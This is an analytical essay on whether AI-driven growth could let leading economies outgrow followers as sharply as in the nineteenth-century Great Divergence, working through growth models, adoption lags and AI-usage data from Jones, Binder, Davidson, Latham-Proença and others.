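The economist Charles Jones has developed this argument in several recent papers. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises his historical evidence. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, and electricity, the combustion engine and the computer did not raise that rate for long. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has risen by far less.

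Jones's explanation is that production is a chain of tasks and the weakest links limit the whole. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he concludes that growth will speed up only after the vast majority of these links have been automated away. (Binder could reply that the technologies since 1870 all still needed workers, so the steady 2% doesn't tell us what happens when factories can make them.)

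Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP currently spent on those tasks, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Cognitive work accounts for about a third, and doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by about 19%.

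The results depend heavily on σ. Automating all cognitive work would raise output by 50% if σ were 0.5 and would more than triple it if σ were 0.75. But at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, even machines that were infinitely good at 95% of tasks would multiply output by only 3.6. If all other economies made that gain while a follower's output stayed flat, the follower's share of output would fall from 49% to 21%, a much smaller loss than the historical one. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year.

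Binder thinks bottlenecks matter less because workers can switch tasks. If people are still needed for one task in 20, those who did the other 19 can move to it, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of labour. He expects someone to have found a way to automate the last task by then.

The two calculations differ mainly in what happens to the displaced workers. Jones and Tonetti's formula keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks at its present level, while Binder assumes the entire workforce moves into them. His ceiling is high enough for a second Great Divergence, which requires only a tenfold rise relative to the follower. But reaching that ceiling would be difficult if few people could learn the last tasks, such as Jones and Tonetti's examples of rewiring a renovated building and caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night.

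*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three scenarios. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed because switching occupations takes time. US growth still reaches 15% a year, with no contribution from advances in robotics. Korinek and colleagues don't estimate how likely this scenario is. It would leave American output 32% higher in 2030 than without AI. If every economy except the follower gained as much, a follower with 49% of world output would see its share fall to about 42%.

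Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over a longer period, with AI helping to produce new ideas and workers free to move between tasks. If automation continues as it has in the past, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and becomes infinite around 2060. These results depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated in each year. Using those estimates, Jones and Tonetti find that machines across the business sector have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers. Halving the estimates reduces that to 0.1 points.

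Their model does allow explosive growth once machines can do everything, so much of the disagreement with Binder is about when that will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones's reasoning but expects automation to come sooner. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, while Bayesian Investor predicts at least 30%. If emerging economies kept growing at today's 4.4%, growth of 13% would give the United States a growth lead over them of eight points a year, close to China's lead over the rest of the world in the 2000s. Growth of 30% would give it a lead of 22 points.

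## What happens when the growth gap changes over time

The durations calculated so far all assume a constant growth gap, but forecasts of very fast growth rarely have it arrive all at once. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, the growth gap between the US and an economy growing at a steady 4.4% would widen from under two percentage points in 2030 to more than eight in 2040.

Allowing for a changing gap takes only a small alteration to the formula. Under a constant gap, the follower's log-odds fall by the gap multiplied by the number of years. If the gap changes, each year subtracts its own gap:

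log-odds after t years = starting log-odds − sum of the gap over those t years

On a graph of the gap against time, the sum is the area under the line. Repeating the loss of 1820 to 1950 takes a sum of 2.3, or 230 percentage points. A constant gap of 50 points a year reaches that total in 4.6 years. A gap that starts at 10 points and widens by 10 each year reaches it early in the seventh year. The final share is the same whatever order the yearly gaps come in.

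China's recovery shows how far a projection can go wrong when a growth gap narrows. Projecting its 1990s growth lead forward gave it 28% of world output in 2025, well above the actual 19.6%. Adding up the gaps period by period (eight years at 6.8 points, ten at 7.1, ten at 4.5 and five at 1.4) gives 177 points, which takes China from 4.0% to 19.7%. This result is close to the actual share because the gaps were calculated from the shares.

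### A slow start

An automated economy could double every year only if it already had the right mix of industries. The United States today makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few of the machine tools and raw metals needed to build more factories. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder estimates how long it would take to change this mix.

He begins with a simple case in which investors put part of the country's output into fully automated factories, which reinvest everything they make. About 13% of US GDP now goes into physical capital such as buildings, equipment and housing. If all of that went to the automated factories instead, total output would double in about five years. If only 0.1% of GDP went to them, it would double in about twelve years. Cutting the investment 130-fold delays the doubling by only seven years because the factories' own growth soon outweighs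 what investors add.

Binder's main model covers 71 industries. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much of each industry's capacity to use and where to build more, while consumption and foreign trade stay at today's level. The planner's final goal hardly matters, because over a long enough period, the fastest way to get more of any product is to expand machinery, metals and construction first and switch to that product near the end.

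Binder tracks the economy's size by its utilities, mainly electricity, because everything needs energy. Utilities are also the slowest of the important industries to expand. Machinery and metals double within months because the United States makes so little of them relative to what rapid growth requires. The table shows his results for factories that keep today's working hours and pay for their robots and chips. The last column adds a follower that starts with 49% of world output and doesn't grow, while everyone else expands as fast as the utilities.

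| Utilities output | Years after full automation | Average growth since previous row (% a year) | Follower's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 0 | – | 49 |
| 2 times | 4.3 | 16 | 32 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 36 | 19 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 46 | 11 |

Growth eventually settles at 53% a year. If the gap were 53 points from the start, the follower would drop to 9% in 4.3 years. In the model, the follower is still at 32% by then and takes about eight years to reach 9%, nearly four years longer than with a constant gap. If existing factories ran around the clock, the build-up would add only about two years. Such a delay matters most at the widest gaps, because two extra years lengthen an 11.5-year decline by a sixth but nearly double a 2.3-year one.

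New factories also take time to build. With round-the-clock operation, half of output reinvested and a six-month wait before new capital comes into use, the utilities double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3 years. Even if growth got no faster after that, they would expand tenfold in under ten years.

The build-up could be slower than this, because investors might hesitate at first and no real economy allocates its resources as well as Binder's planner does. It could also be faster, because industry may have shifted a long way towards automation before AI can do every job, and a leader could buy machine tools abroad, which the model rules out.

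The build-up would also delay any gap that comes from different rates of reinvestment. In a mature automated economy, reinvesting all output instead of half shortens the doubling time from 20 months to about 12, but the advantage is much smaller at the beginning. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, the first doubling takes 2.4 years at the highest rates of reinvestment and 2.6 years if the economy reinvests half its output. Early growth depends on how fast the machinery industries can expand, and reinvesting more than about 70% of output doesn't speed it up. Two countries that automated at the same time would therefore stay close for a few years, even if one reinvested considerably more.

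### A gap that keeps widening

Binder's growth rate levels off because he assumes technology stays the same. If machines became easier to make as production expanded, growth would keep speeding up. Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, point out that if robots became twice as easy to make, their numbers would grow twice as fast. They look at how costs have fallen with experience in other industries and conclude that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled.

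Davidson applies this idea to competition between countries in his Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Once AI and robots can replace workers, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. He expects the result to be superexponential growth, meaning growth whose rate itself rises over time. If every country's growth rate rises with its own output, a larger country grows faster than a smaller one, and the difference in their growth rates keeps increasing. He illustrates this with the equation

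Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is a country's initial output, t is the number of years and k is a constant, the same for every country. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so a country that doubles its output also doubles its growth rate.

Suppose two economies have no contact with each other. One initially produces 200 units a year and grows at 10%, while the other produces 100 and grows at 5%. The larger economy's output after t years is 200 / (1 − 0.1t) and the smaller one's is 100 / (1 − 0.05t).

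| Years | Larger economy: output | Growth (%) | Smaller economy: output | Growth (%) | Gap (points) | Larger economy's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 10 | 100 | 5 | 5 | 67 |
| 5 | 400 | 20 | 133 | 7 | 13 | 75 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 50 | 167 | 8 | 42 | 86 |
| 9 | 2,000 | 100 | 182 | 9 | 91 | 92 |
| 9.5 | 4,000 | 200 | 190 | 10 | 190 | 95 |

Over 9.5 years, the smaller economy's output falls about tenfold relative to the larger one's, as happened to China and India relative to everyone else between 1820 and 1950. With a constant gap, the same fall would take 47 years at the starting value of five points and 15 months at the final value of 190 points. Only the average gap, about 25 points, gives the right answer, and nobody could know the average in advance. The change would look undramatic for most of the period, since more than half of the fall in log-odds comes in the last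 year and a half.

This example uses the fastest feedback in Davidson and Hadshar's range, in which one doubling of output doubles the growth rate. They also cite an estimate that the economy as a whole has needed about three doublings for an equivalent improvement. Under that estimate, if the larger economy still started at 10%, the smaller one would start at about 8%, and the tenfold fall would take 25 years instead of 9.5. The equation in the original example also cannot hold for long in any real economy, because it makes the larger economy's output infinite in the tenth year.

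### Half of world output as a threshold

The economies in the example are isolated, but real countries trade. As Davidson acknowledges, trade lets countries draw on one another's output to grow, so a country's growth depends on the size of its whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it cut itself off while everyone else kept trading, it would face a bloc about three times its size and fall behind. In his model, a country or bloc can outgrow the rest without trading with them only if it starts with more than half of world output.

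To get from a quarter of world output to a half, the United States would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's. At a gap of 50 points, that would take 2.2 years. Davidson thinks it quite plausible that a lead in AI could take the country past half, and he uses Britain's eightfold rise to support this. The same rise would take the United States to about 70%, and China, which he puts at 20%, to two-thirds.

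But Britain's rise took centuries, and the threefold rise it made after 1700 would only bring the United States to roughly half of world output, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the United States would cross the threshold. The result also depends on the starting share, which is about 15% when output is adjusted for price differences between countries. From there, the eightfold rise would take the United States to 59% and the threefold rise to 35%.

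A group of allies might start above half. Davidson's shares for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia total 50.5% at market exchange rates. When the shares are adjusted for prices, the United States, the European Union and Britain together have only about 31%, and the other three are too small to make up the difference. The adjusted figures seem more relevant here, because market exchange rates show what a country can buy from others, but a bloc that has stopped trading with outsiders has to rely on what it can make.

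Even a 50.5% majority of world output would give the bloc very little advantage at first. Under Davidson's equation, its output would have to rise about 400-fold before it reached 90% of the world total. A bloc that started with two-thirds would need only an eightfold rise.

Breaking off trade would also reduce a country's output, since no country makes everything it needs. Computer chips, for example, depend on specialised companies in many countries. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. He thinks a leader might accept this because an economy growing fast enough would soon recover. But in his equation, cutting output to a third also cuts the growth rate to a third. A country growing at 10% before the break would take 20 years to regain its former output, and one growing at 100% would take two. A leader would therefore do better to wait until growth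 was extremely fast or to withdraw from trade gradually. Davidson considers gradual withdrawal more plausible.

The members of a bloc might also distrust one another. If 51 people out of 100 could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. The second reply doesn't apply to an alliance, the only one of these groups that might already have a majority. Davidson worries more that followers would copy the leader's technology.

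*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two economies that differ in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI encourages wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Whether a lead grows or fades depends on whether these effects outweigh copying by the follower and the difficulty of expanding quickly. Two outcomes were common across thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, early leads faded. In others, even modest leads grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI, because wide use and reinvestment were enough.

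The simulations assume that AI can fully replace human workers, and they don't show which outcome is more likely in reality. But they suggest that the gap in the first few years is a poor predictor of the later gap, since the same small lead can lead to either outcome.

### When growth meets its limits

If the growth gap narrows over time, the follower's total loss may never reach the historical one. Suppose the gap starts at 50 points and shrinks at a continuous rate of 20% a year. The yearly gaps eventually add up to 250 points, slightly more than the 230 required, and the loss takes nearly 13 years instead of the 4.6 it would take with a constant gap. If the gap shrinks at 25% a year, the total is only 200 points, so the follower's share settles at about 11.5% and never falls to 9%.

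Resource limits could narrow the growth gap by slowing the leader. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them at that scale would do too much damage to the climate. At today's costs, an economy that relied on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would double about every two years rather than every year. If a leader had to switch after its output had quadrupled, it would take 4.6 years to grow tenfold relative to a follower whose output stayed constant, compared with 3.3 years without the switch.

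Energy would eventually limit growth on Earth. In the appendix to their Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet. That is enough for 100 trillion robots using 100 watts each, about as much power as a human body uses. Fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots existed when they wrote, so the number could grow a billionfold.

The economy as a whole has much less room to grow, because it already uses a lot of energy. The same 5% of sunlight is about 500 times what people use today, or nine doublings. At one doubling a year, the world would reach that limit in nine years. If the growth rate instead doubled with every three doublings of output, as it has in the wider economy, it would take less than four years. Output could rise further than energy use if machines became more efficient, so 500-fold is only a rough ceiling.

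A ceiling at that level still allows a second Great Divergence against a static follower, which takes only 3.3 doublings of the leader's output. But it would limit how far a fast-growing follower fell behind. A follower growing at two-thirds of the leader's rate would still have about 11% of world output when the leader reached the ceiling. The earlier example of a leader growing at 100% and a follower at 80% would be impossible, because it requires the leader's output to rise 100,000-fold.

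After the leader stops growing, the follower can catch up. The growth gap then becomes negative, and each year raises the follower's log-odds instead of lowering them. China has already caught up in this way, though more slowly and without any ceiling on growth. By 2025 it had regained about 70% of the log-odds it lost between 1820 and 1950, based on a comparison of Maddison's figures with the IMF's. If energy set the final limit, countries' eventual shares might depend less on who automated first than on how much land and sea each could cover with solar panels.

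Davidson suggests that a leader could prevent this recovery by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, and nobody owns the rest. Suppose a country has reached 90% of world output through better technology. If everyone stays on Earth, the others eventually acquire the same technology and catch up. But if countries first divide up the solar system's resources in proportion to their output, the leader keeps 90% of them even after its technological lead is gone. In the formula, the growth gap would fall to zero but never turn negative. *How to make the future better* describes the same danger and says that companies as well as countries might make a temporary lead permanent.

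A proportional division would preserve the leader's share without increasing it. A country with 60% of world output would end up with nearly everything only if being first brought a large extra advantage. An episode of Forethought's podcast lists some possible advantages, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to learn from failed attempts, and the use of material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. Davidson leaves the question open. He notes that other countries might see what was coming and refuse to let one country take everything, though the leader might be able to reassure them with a credible promise to respect their sovereignty.

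In a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Davidson guesses that Earth has enough room for superexponential growth to give one side a decisive advantage without expanding into space. That is plausible for a leader that starts with two-thirds of world output, since growing eightfold would take it to 90%. A bloc that starts with 50.5% would need to grow 400-fold to reach that share, which would raise world output to about 220 times today's level. That is only a little more than one doubling below the rough ceiling of 500 times.

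## When followers adopt the same technology late

China outgrew the rest of the world after 1978 largely by adopting technologies that richer countries had used for decades. Followers could adopt AI in the same way. The leader would grow faster only from the time it automated until the follower did, so how far the follower fell behind would depend on how many years late it was.

Latham-Proença (2026) models this case in *Catch-up growth after AI*, written for Coefficient Giving, where Binder also works. In his model, poorer economies get the same boost to growth as the leading economies, but a fixed number of years later. He counts China among the leaders. The followers are the other low- and middle-income countries, which have 5.4 billion people and an average income of $4,200. Together they produce about a fifth of world output at market exchange rates.

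### Why a poorer economy automates later

Like Korinek and Suh, Latham-Proença divides production into tasks that machines gradually take over. Companies automate a task once machines become the cheaper option. Difficult tasks need more expensive machines, but the cost of using machines falls by the same percentage each year for every task.

Suppose a worker in the leading economy does a task for $10 and a worker in the poorer economy does it for $2. The relevant figure is the cost per task, which differs less between countries than wages do. Latham-Proença's example is an accountant in Malawi who earns about a thirtieth of a Seattle accountant's wage but also processes fewer accounts.

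Suppose also that a machine could do the task for $40 in the leading economy and $80 in the poorer one, where loans cost more, the power supply is unreliable and engineers are scarce. If machine costs halve every three years, machines become as cheap as workers in the leading economy after six years, when their cost has fallen from $40 to $10. In the poorer economy, the cost has to fall from $80 to $2, which takes 16 years, so the task is automated there ten years later.

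A harder task, for which machines cost 16 times as much, would take 12 years longer in both economies, and the poorer one would still be ten years late. Since the delay is the same for every task, the poorer economy's path of automation is a copy of the leader's, shifted by D years:

D = h × log2(R)

Here h is the number of years machine costs take to halve. R, the poorer economy's disadvantage, is its ratio of machine costs to labour costs divided by the leader's. In the example, the ratios are 40 (80 to 2) and 4 (40 to 10), so R is 10. The base-2 logarithm of 10 is 3.3, and multiplying it by an h of three years gives a lag of about ten years. Latham-Proença uses ten years as his central value.

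Leading and following economies need very different mixes of tasks done, so the lag is not the same for every task. In *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF paper on sub-Saharan Africa, Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues (2026) estimate that nearly 80% of the region's jobs have little exposure to existing AI, compared with about 45% in Europe. If AI takes over office work years before robots can farm or build, economies that depend on manual work will miss more of the early boost than a fixed lag implies.

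### A loss that stops

In Latham-Proença's central case, automation in the leading economies takes 15 years and raises their growth from 2% to 18% a year, the rate in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy. This boost, called B, is 16 percentage points. The follower goes through the same acceleration ten years later, and then the two growth rates are equal again.

By then, the follower has missed the equivalent of ten years of the full boost. The yearly gaps add up to B × D, so the delay leaves the follower's income lower by a factor of

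e^(B × D)

With a boost of 16 points and a lag of ten years, this is e^1.6, or 4.95.

Strictly, the formula compares the poorer economy with what it would have been if it had automated without delay. It also gives the leader's relative gain if the two economies would have grown at the same rate without AI. Latham-Proença assumes that, without AI, incomes would grow 2.5% a year in poorer countries and 2% in richer ones. Over 25 years, that difference reduces the leader's relative gain from 4.95-fold to about 4.4-fold.

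The table applies his central case to a follower with 49% of world output, assuming that everyone else grows like the leader and that ordinary growth is the same everywhere.

| Years since the leader began to automate | Leader's boost (points a year) | Follower's boost (points a year) | Leader's relative gain | Follower's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.04 | 48 |
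| 10 | 10.2 | 0 | 1.4 | 41 |
| 15 | 16 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 27 |
| 20 | 16 | 10.2 | 4.4 | 18 |
| 25 | 16 | 16 | 4.95 | 16 |

The follower's share then stays at 16%, about what China and India held in 1913. The growth gap is widest around year 14, at about 14 percentage points, when the leader has almost finished automating and the follower has barely begun. If that gap persisted, the follower's share of world output would fall to 9% around year 25 and 1% around year 41.

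The countries Latham-Proença has in mind start with a smaller share of world output. If their populations grew no faster than the leaders', that share would fall from about 20% to about 5%.

The loss would be smaller if automation stopped early. If machines took over only three-quarters of the work that people do now, the leader's growth would reach 12.1% and the final ratio would be 2.7 instead of 4.95. If they took over half, growth would reach 7.7% and the ratio would be 1.8.

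The loss has a limit only because the leader's growth levels off. Latham-Proença also considers other possibilities. If the boost fades, the follower catches up, because it is still growing quickly after the leader has slowed. The follower could also catch up by outgrowing the leader, but he thinks this would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy, rather than from robots and factories, which have to be paid for and shipped.

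The third possibility is that growth keeps accelerating, and then even a short lag can cause a very large loss. Suppose the leader's output follows the superexponential path 100 / (1 − 0.1t), with t in years, and the follower takes the same path one year later. The leader is 10% ahead at the start, 20% ahead after five years and 100% ahead after nine. After 9.9 years it produces 11 times as much as the follower, so a one-year lag has caused a loss as large as the Great Divergence.

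### Lags that would repeat the Great Divergence

If growth levels off, a tenfold fall in the follower's odds requires B × D to equal 2.3. At a boost of 16 points, the follower would have to be about 14 years late. At a boost of 69 points, enough to double output every year, it would have to be only 3.3 years late.

The loss would take just as long at constant growth gaps of 16 and 69 points. But a follower only one year late would lose much less, however long the leader kept doubling.

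The table shows the final share of a follower that starts with 49% of world output.

| Follower's lag | Final share with a boost of 16 points (%) | 30 points (%) | 69 points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 45 | 42 | 32 |
| 3 years | 37 | 28 | 11 |
| 5 years | 30 | 18 | 3 |
| 10 years | 16 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 15 years | 8 | 1 | under 0.01 |

Each extra year of delay lowers the follower's final odds by 15% at 16 points and by half at 69 points. If the leader's output doubled every year, a ten-year lag would reduce a follower's share of world output from half to a thousandth.

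Followers might not lag that long when growth is so rapid, however. Between 1820 and 1950, China and India missed a growth boost of about 1.8 percentage points for 130 years. A boost of 16 points is about nine times as large. If adoption also became nine times faster, the lag would shrink to about 14 years, and the follower would end up with the same share as China and India did. The loss would happen sooner, but it would be no larger unless growth sped up more than adoption.

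Latham-Proença's model gives a reason to expect some of this shortening. The lag is proportional to the time in which machine costs halve, so cheaper machines help the follower catch up as well as helping the leader take off. Substituting the formula for the lag into the final ratio gives

final ratio = R^(B × h / 0.69)

In the central case, the exponent is 0.16 × 3 / 0.69, or about 0.7, so the final ratio is ten to the power of 0.7, or about 5. If machine costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the leader would automate in half the time, but the lag would also halve, to five years. With the same 16-point boost, the final ratio would be only 2.2. Bringing it back to about 5 would require a 32-point boost.

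For this reason, Latham-Proença thinks a very fast takeoff is hard to reconcile with a very long lag. But the formula assumes that the follower's disadvantage, R, stays constant. If an electricity shortage or an export ban made machines harder to obtain just as the leader took off, R would rise and the lag could lengthen even while machine costs fell.

### Lags in earlier technologies

To estimate the lag, Latham-Proença relies on *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which covers 25 technologies, from the mechanical spindle of 1779 to the internet, in 139 countries.

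For each technology, Comin and Mestieri fit a curve to its use in each country over time. A later start to the curve means a longer adoption lag, which is the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country. A lower curve means a lower intensity of use, which is how heavily the country uses the technology once it has arrived. A country where a few people bought cars early but most never did would have a short lag and a low intensity. The table gives averages for some of the technologies.

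| Technology | Year of invention | Adoption lag (years) | Intensity of use (% of Western level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83 |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 69 | 72 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 | 48 |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 48 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47 |

Adoption lags have shortened everywhere, and faster outside the West, so newer technologies reach poorer countries with less delay relative to richer ones. But differences in how intensively countries use a technology are larger for newer technologies than for those of the early nineteenth century. This second trend is much less regular. Outside the West, a technology's invention date explains 41% of the variation in lags but only 11% of the variation in intensity, and people in poorer countries came closer to Western levels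 of use with computers than with cars, an older technology.

Western countries also took time to adopt each invention, so these lags are longer than the delay between leader and follower. Latham-Proença instead compares the fastest tenth of countries with the slowest tenth, and finds a gap of about six years for computers and the internet and eight for mobile phones. He adds a few years because poorer countries use new technologies less intensively, which brings his estimate of the delay to ten years.

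He also considers lags of 15 and 20 years realistic. With a 16-point boost, they would produce final ratios of 11 and 25, so lags he considers realistic could cause a loss as large as the Great Divergence. Arrival lags alone, at six to eight years, would produce ratios of only 2.6 to 3.6.

Comin and Mestieri's simulations can also be used to check the formula e^(B × D). Comin and Mestieri estimate that technologies reached non-Western countries 42.5 years later than Western ones in 1820, and they model the Industrial Revolution as a rise in growth at the technological frontier from 0.2% to 2% a year. With a boost of 1.8 points and a lag of 42.5 years, the formula gives a ratio of 2.15. When they keep lags and intensity at their initial levels, the income gap widens by a factor of 2.1 by 2000, close to the formula's result.

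The actual income gap widened by a factor of 3.9. When both adoption lags and intensity of use change as they did historically, the simulated gap widens by a factor of 2.95, about three-quarters of the real increase. When only the lags change, the gap widens in the nineteenth century but closes in the twentieth, leaving relative incomes in 2000 almost where they were in 1820. The gap persisted because non-Western countries adopted new technologies sooner and sooner but used them less intensively than Western countries did.

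### Who uses AI today

AI chatbots have reached most countries with hardly any delay. During one week in February 2026, people in at least 176 countries used Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Countries differ much more in how many of their people use AI than in when chatbots arrived.

The table shows Microsoft's estimates of the share of people who use generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in the richer Global North and the poorer Global South. The latest figures come from a Chinese news report, IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The rest come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026).

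| Period | Global North (%) | Global South (%) | Difference (points) | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 22.9 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| July–December 2025 | 24.7 | 14.1 | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5 | 15.4 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8 | 16.2 | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap has widened in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but it has hardly changed as a ratio, which is closer to how Comin and Mestieri measure intensity. If the South keeps adding users at its recent pace, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in late 2028, about three and a half years behind. That lag would be short by historical standards. But if the same lag applied to automating production and the leader's output doubled every year, it would be long enough for a follower's output to fall tenfold relative to the leader's.

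AI use varies widely between regions, which the averages don't show. Schindler and colleagues use Microsoft's data for 2025 to put it at 30% in North America, 9% in sub-Saharan Africa and 8% in South Asia. The countries that build AI don't necessarily use it most. According to IT之家, the United States ranked 21st in the second quarter of 2026, at 33%, while Singapore was at 64% and South Korea had risen from 37% to nearly 41% in three months.

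Microsoft's figures are least reliable where people mostly go online by phone. The *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (2025) explains that Microsoft observes activity on desktop computers and estimates mobile activity from each country's ratio of mobile to desktop use. The measure also counts someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who uses one all day, so it shows little about how heavily people use AI.

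Fan and Nguyen (2026), in *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, come closer to measuring that by examining what people use AI for. Their data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, which sorts samples of about a million conversations with Claude by the occupation whose work they resemble. Fan and Nguyen calculate an index that is zero when AI use per worker is the same in well-paid and badly paid occupations, and approaches one when nearly all AI use is in the best-paid occupations.

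The index is 0.49 in the United States and 0.98 in Tanzania, where professionals make up less than 5% of workers. Tanzania has AI, but almost none of its farmers, labourers and service workers use it for their jobs. But use is spreading to lower-paid work in a growing number of countries. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the following three months. The data cover only Claude, so some of the decline may reflect changes in who chooses it over other chatbots. They also leave out China, where Anthropic doesn't operate.

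All these figures measure the use of software that anyone with an internet connection can try. Growth of tens of percent a year would depend on robots, factories and power plants, which spread more slowly. Schindler and colleagues show that people in sub-Saharan Africa took up mobile phones and the internet quickly but electricity slowly, and automated factories need a great deal of electricity.

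### Adoption that never finishes

Latham-Proença's model assumes that the follower eventually automates as much as the leader. A serious objection is that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies. Parts of the world still lack reliable electricity more than a century after its introduction. If AI followed the same pattern, the follower's growth would level off below the leader's, and its share would keep falling even after the lag ended.

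Suppose the follower starts ten years late and automates only three-quarters of the work its people do, while the leader automates everything. In Latham-Proença's model, the follower's growth reaches 12.1% a year and the leader's reaches 18%. After 25 years, the leader has gained sevenfold on the follower, compared with fivefold if the follower had automated fully. The gain passes tenfold about six years later and keeps growing at nearly 6% a year for as long as the difference in automation lasts.

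Latham-Proença accepts that missing infrastructure or weak institutions could make the follower's boost smaller as well as later. He argues that adding a few years to the lag is a simple and conservative way to allow for this, since a permanently smaller boost would increase the loss. This reasonably defends his conclusion that delay is costly, but it doesn't support treating 4.95 as a limit on the loss. Comin and Mestieri's results suggest that incomplete use of a technology matters at least as much as its late arrival.

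Followers sometimes skip a stage and overtake earlier adopters. Sub-Saharan Africa largely skipped landlines and went straight to mobile phones, and Schindler and colleagues describe it as a world leader in mobile money, which lets people without bank accounts send payments by phone. Early trials suggest AI could also help in farming, the region's largest source of jobs. In one study that Schindler and colleagues cite, farmers who received AI advice by text message had crop yields about 17% higher than similar farmers who did not.

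The rewards for adopting AI could also be much greater than those for adopting earlier technologies. A country that was slow to install telephones lost a little growth each year, whereas one that is slow to automate might lose 16 percentage points or more. Latham-Proença expects such high returns to speed up adoption where companies have only lacked a reason to invest. High returns would help less where companies lack electricity, skilled workers or the foreign currency to buy machines, or where manufacturers sell their limited supply of robots to high-wage countries first.

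## Whether leads shorten as progress speeds up

Faster growth increases a late follower's loss only if copying doesn't speed up as much. AI researchers have debated whether copying would speed up as much, but mostly for the leading companies and countries, whose closest rivals are months behind. Poorer countries may need ten years or so to follow.

### A thirty-year lead in three years

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has said that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Some people found this reassuring, because no country became powerful enough during the Industrial Revolution to defeat all the others together. Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's picture in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but still gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become that powerful.

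He began with military history, judging that several times in the last 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. These comparisons leave out supplies and politics. The German army of 1939, sent back to 1910, might soon have run out of fuel. American forces in Afghanistan faced opponents whose main weapons dated from the 1980s, but the war still ended in political defeat.

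If a 30-year lead was once decisive, a three-year lead would be enough in a world moving ten times as fast, and a lead of under four months would be enough at a hundred times the speed. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could keep such a lead because leaks and spying depend on people, who would not work ten times faster. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still took four more years to build a bomb. The project also would not have to sell its discoveries to survive. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit at that time.

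In his illustration, the leading project starts a year ahead and its lead narrows to six months. He equates six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. For a six-month lead to equal 30 years, progress would have to be 60 times as fast.

### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later found a more basic mistake and withdrew the argument. He had treated a lead in ideas (how many more discoveries the leader can use) as if it were a lead in time (how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present position).

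He explains the difference with two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. If both accelerate at three metres per second squared, the first car is 14 metres ahead when the second sets off, and 77 metres ahead seven seconds later. The distance keeps growing, but the second car passes every point three seconds after the first. Projects that made all their own discoveries and kept them secret would behave like this. Latham-Proença's model has the same structure, with a fixed lag.

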